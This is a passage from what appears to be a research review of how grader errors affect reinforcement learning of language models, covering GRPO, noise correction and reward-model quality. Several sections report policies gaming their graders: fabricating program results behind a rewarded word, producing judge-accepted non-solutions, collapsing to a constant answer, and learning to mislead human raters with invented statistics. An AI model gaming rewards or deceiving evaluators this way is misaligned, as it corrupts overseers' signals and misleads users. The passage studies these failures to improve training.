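The untrained model solved 12.8%. The change in every row was in the predicted direction, but the runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would have caught up with the clean one.

The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ, possibly because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation. When most answers are wrong, a grader that accepts 70% of the wrong ones produces rewards that vary widely, which makes each update weaker. For a question that the model gets right 13% of the time, the formula predicts learning about 2.3 times as fast with the grader whose only errors are rejecting correct answers. Near the end of training, it predicts faster learning with the grader that accepts wrong answers.

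*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) cautions against concluding that false positives are generally worse than false negatives. In its coding experiments, the best score was 0.896 when the grader accepted 5% of wrong programs and rejected 50% of correct ones, and 0.878 when the rates were swapped. But swapping the rates also changes the grader's overall accuracy unless half the programs are correct, and individual runs vary.

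### How much random error a policy tolerates

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reversed the rewards for every answer to some questions, so that wrong answers earned the reward and correct ones did not. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% of questions reversed, compared with 75.9% when none were. Presumably nothing marked which questions were reversed, so the policy learned what earned the most reward across all of them, and correct reasoning was still rewarded on 60%. The very low starting score suggests that some of the gain came from learning to present answers in the expected form.

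Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed when only 30% of questions were reversed. J was 0.4, a level at which the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse. The theory omits many differences between models, such as how often they answer correctly before training, so the tolerance measured on one model doesn't reliably predict another's.

A KL penalty also changes the prediction, because it stops the policy from eliminating wrong answers entirely. The formula for the optimal policy implies that training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(J/β). Suppose the base policy is right 30% of the time and the penalty coefficient β is 0.2. Training with a perfect grader raises accuracy to 98%, but training with a grader whose J is 0.5 raises it to only 84%, however long training lasts. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025) prove that noise lowers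 final accuracy in this way for GRPO too.

They also tried to correct for the grader's errors by subtracting FP from each recorded reward and dividing the result by J, as CleanRM does for ratings. The table shows two small models' accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems.

| J | Qwen3, uncorrected | Qwen3, corrected | Llama 3.2, uncorrected | Llama 3.2, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
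| 1.0 | 74.3% | – | 65.7% | – |
| 0.8 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 60.1% | 70.6% |
| 0.7 | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| 0.5 | 65.9% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| 0.3 | 62.2% | 68.3% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 0.1 | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

The correction is simpler than it looks. Training compares each answer with its group's average, so subtracting FP from every reward has no effect. What remains is division by J, which does the same as weakening the KL penalty. In the example with a J of 0.5, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.1 would restore the 98%. (Standard GRPO would cancel the division when it divides by the standard deviation, so the researchers used a variant that omits that step for these results.)

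It is therefore odd that Llama 3.2 gained more than ten points at a J of 0.8, where the correction enlarges reward differences by only a quarter, and did better than with perfect rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also helps the model generalize, but the original penalty may have been too strong, or the runs may have differed by chance. The large losses without correction may also partly reflect the training setup, since Gupta and Joshi recovered about six points by restoring clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update.

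El Mansouri and colleagues then used two existing reward models as graders, without adding errors. One had a J of 0.59 and the other 0.46. The grader with the higher J trained the worse policy. Llama 3.2 reached 52.5% with that grader and 64.0% with the other, and the correction raised these figures to 59.2% and 68.5%. J ranked the graders in the wrong order, probably because their errors weren't random. The researchers had also measured the error rates on a sample whose wrong answers they had created themselves, and the policy's own mistakes may have been harder to spot.

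The correction has also helped outside mathematics. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) trained agents to operate a computer by clicking and typing. A model judged from the final screenshot whether the agent had completed its task. Corrected rewards raised success rates by an average of 12.6 percentage points over the untrained agent, 5.1 points more than uncorrected rewards did.

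### Errors that the policy can trigger

Random errors give the policy no pattern to exploit. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared them with errors that depend on the content of the output. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, introducing one kind of grader error at a time.

| Error in the grader | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters |
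|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models were right 20.6% and 16.2% of the time. At the start, the random errors were far more common than the errors tied to a word, but they did much less harm.

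The two words had different effects because of the text that came with them. Models rewarded for "Certainly" opened with that word and then usually did the sum correctly. Once nearly every output earned the reward, training no longer pushed them to improve. Models rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a computer program and made up its result. Training reinforced the made-up results, and these models lost the ability to do sums.

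Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with dozens of three-word phrases, measuring how common each phrase was before training and whether outputs containing it were better or worse than average. Rewarding a common phrase that appeared in worse outputs led to collapse. If the phrase appeared in better outputs, accuracy rose and then stalled. A rarer phrase that appeared in worse outputs tended to disappear before the policy could exploit it. These outcomes cannot be predicted from the grader's error rate. For instance, a grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it produced a worse policy. This was probably because it pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

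The error also had to be reliable. When the grader accepted "python" outputs only half the time, the policy didn't exploit the word, and training went almost as well as with a perfect grader. At 80%, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. This is probably because an output that relies on the trick earns only 0.5 on average if the trick works half the time, while a model that learns to do the sums earns more than 0.8. By the same reasoning, a policy would probably use a trick that fools raters half the time mainly on questions it can't answer well without it.

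Wrongly rejecting correct answers was less dangerous, even when the grader did so systematically. In one test, the grader rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and after a delay its accuracy improved as usual. Raters who dislike some harmless style could similarly change how a model writes without making it less accurate. But if they reject everything on some subject, the model gets no useful signal on that subject.

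Using a perfect grader for one training step in ten largely repaired the cases where accuracy had stalled, but preventing collapse required using it for half the steps. The policies usually kept using the rewarded word and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. These results suggest that repair methods that rely on a few trusted labels may be enough for a mild error but not for one that directly rewards bad work.

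Policies also learn to exploit grading errors that nobody introduced on purpose. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu in which a language model judged mathematics answers. In five of ten runs, the policy collapsed to outputs that the judge accepted even though they didn't solve the problem. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model was rewarded when its answer matched the majority of its own answers to the same question. It learned to give the final answer 0 to unrelated science problems, even when its reasoning had already reached the correct result. Its answers then agreed perfectly, but their agreement no longer indicated that they were correct.

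### Answer keys that repeat the model's own mistakes

Some grading errors are systematic, but the policy can't exploit them all with a single trick. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) studied wrong answer keys taken from a model's own wrong answers. Raters who share the model's misconceptions would produce similar errors.

Earlier work had reported that a model could learn almost as well from wrong answer keys as from correct ones. When Zhu and Kang checked the data, they found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and for others the checking program had failed to recognize an equivalent form. They removed the correct answers from the wrong set and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mixtures of correct and wrong keys.

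The loss of accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong answer keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. The model trained only on wrong keys did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format. The wrong-key model earned far more reward during training than the model with correct keys, because it already tended to give those wrong answers. Training therefore reinforced its mistakes and weakened the incentive to explore other answers.

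None of five improved algorithms reliably repaired the damage when half the answer keys were wrong. One of them corrects for random errors, and the researchers gave it the true error rates. But it assumes that errors are unrelated to the question, and these errors were concentrated on questions that were hard for the model.

Zhu and Kang also examined human errors. They checked 600 database questions with reference queries written by people and found that 372 needed correction. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate when trained on the original queries than on the corrected ones. The errors therefore harmed even large models, though they were errors in reference answers rather than in preferences.

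### The dispute over gains from random rewards

When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A purely random reward has a J of 0, so the model should have learned nothing from it. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on a newer test, AIME 2025. Gupta and Joshi set out three explanations.

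Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which limits each update. They argue that this limit favours behaviours that are already strong, and that this model already tends to reason in a code-like style that suits mathematics. If so, random rewards bring out an existing skill without teaching anything new.

Wu and colleagues suspect that the model had seen the test during pretraining. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a test that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

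Chen and colleagues argue that clipping has too small an effect to explain the gain from random rewards, and that the gain depends on how strong the model already is. They also found such gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly concludes that a model's tolerance of noisy rewards depends on how well its existing abilities fit the task, not only on earlier exposure to the test.

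The weak results on AIME 2025 fit the second explanation best, but AIME problems are also harder, so an existing skill might help less there. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, and each explanation could be partly right. A better score after training does not prove that the labels contained useful information.

### How far the results apply to raters

The evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Most of the tasks are mathematical, and few of the models have more than 32 billion parameters. The dispute over random rewards shows how misleading results from a single family of models can be.

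Most of the experiments also fix the error rates in advance, whereas a real grader's rates can change as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a grader without an answer key caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from stronger ones. Human judgment can get worse in the same way. In one of the reading experiments in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, people's wrong verdicts increased enough to lower J from 0.14 to −0.17, assuming half of the answers were correct. Because J became negative, a policy rewarded by the later verdicts would have learned to give wrong answers.

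Unlike a program, which accepts or rejects one answer at a time, a human rater usually compares two, so a persuasive falsehood does harm only when it beats a better answer. A faulty program also makes the same mistake every time, while an invented statistic might fool one rater and not another, or fool the same rater only on a busy day. The "python" experiment suggests that this inconsistency offers some protection.

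RLHF can weaken that protection because the policy learns from a reward model rather than directly from the raters. If an invented statistic persuades half the raters, the reward model may add a fixed bonus to every output that contains one. Whether the policy learns to invent statistics then depends on how much reward it could gain by answering well instead.
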